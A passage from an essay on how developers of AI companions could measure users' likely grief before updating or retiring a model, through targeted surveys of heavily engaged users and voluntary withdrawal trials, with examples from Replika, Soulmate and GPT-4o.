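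Developers can easily ask users whether they would mourn an AI companion. Some Replika users predicted that they would, and that was a reasonable prediction. When the Soulmate app closed, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites.

Many start-ups already ask customers, "How would you feel if you could no longer use this product?" The marketer Sean Ellis popularised the question to test whether a product has succeeded, with "very disappointed" as the best answer. A developer could also treat that answer as a warning that it needs to withdraw the product carefully.

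Surveys about loss work much better before an update or retirement than before a product's first release, when they are of little use because nobody has used the product for long. Luka in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 could have asked customers who had used their products for years or months.

A random sample would contain few people who are attached to the model. Phang and colleagues recommend studying the most engaged users separately, and a company can identify them from its own records. Two hundred people who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year could have told OpenAI more about the coming protest than thousands of users chosen at random. The company would still have needed a larger survey to estimate how common such feelings were.

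A developer could measure reactions directly by asking volunteers to give up an old model for two weeks and comparing them with others who kept it. Participants would need to know the risks and be able to return to the model at any time. Because people grieve less when they can go back, the trial would probably underestimate the distress caused by a real retirement.
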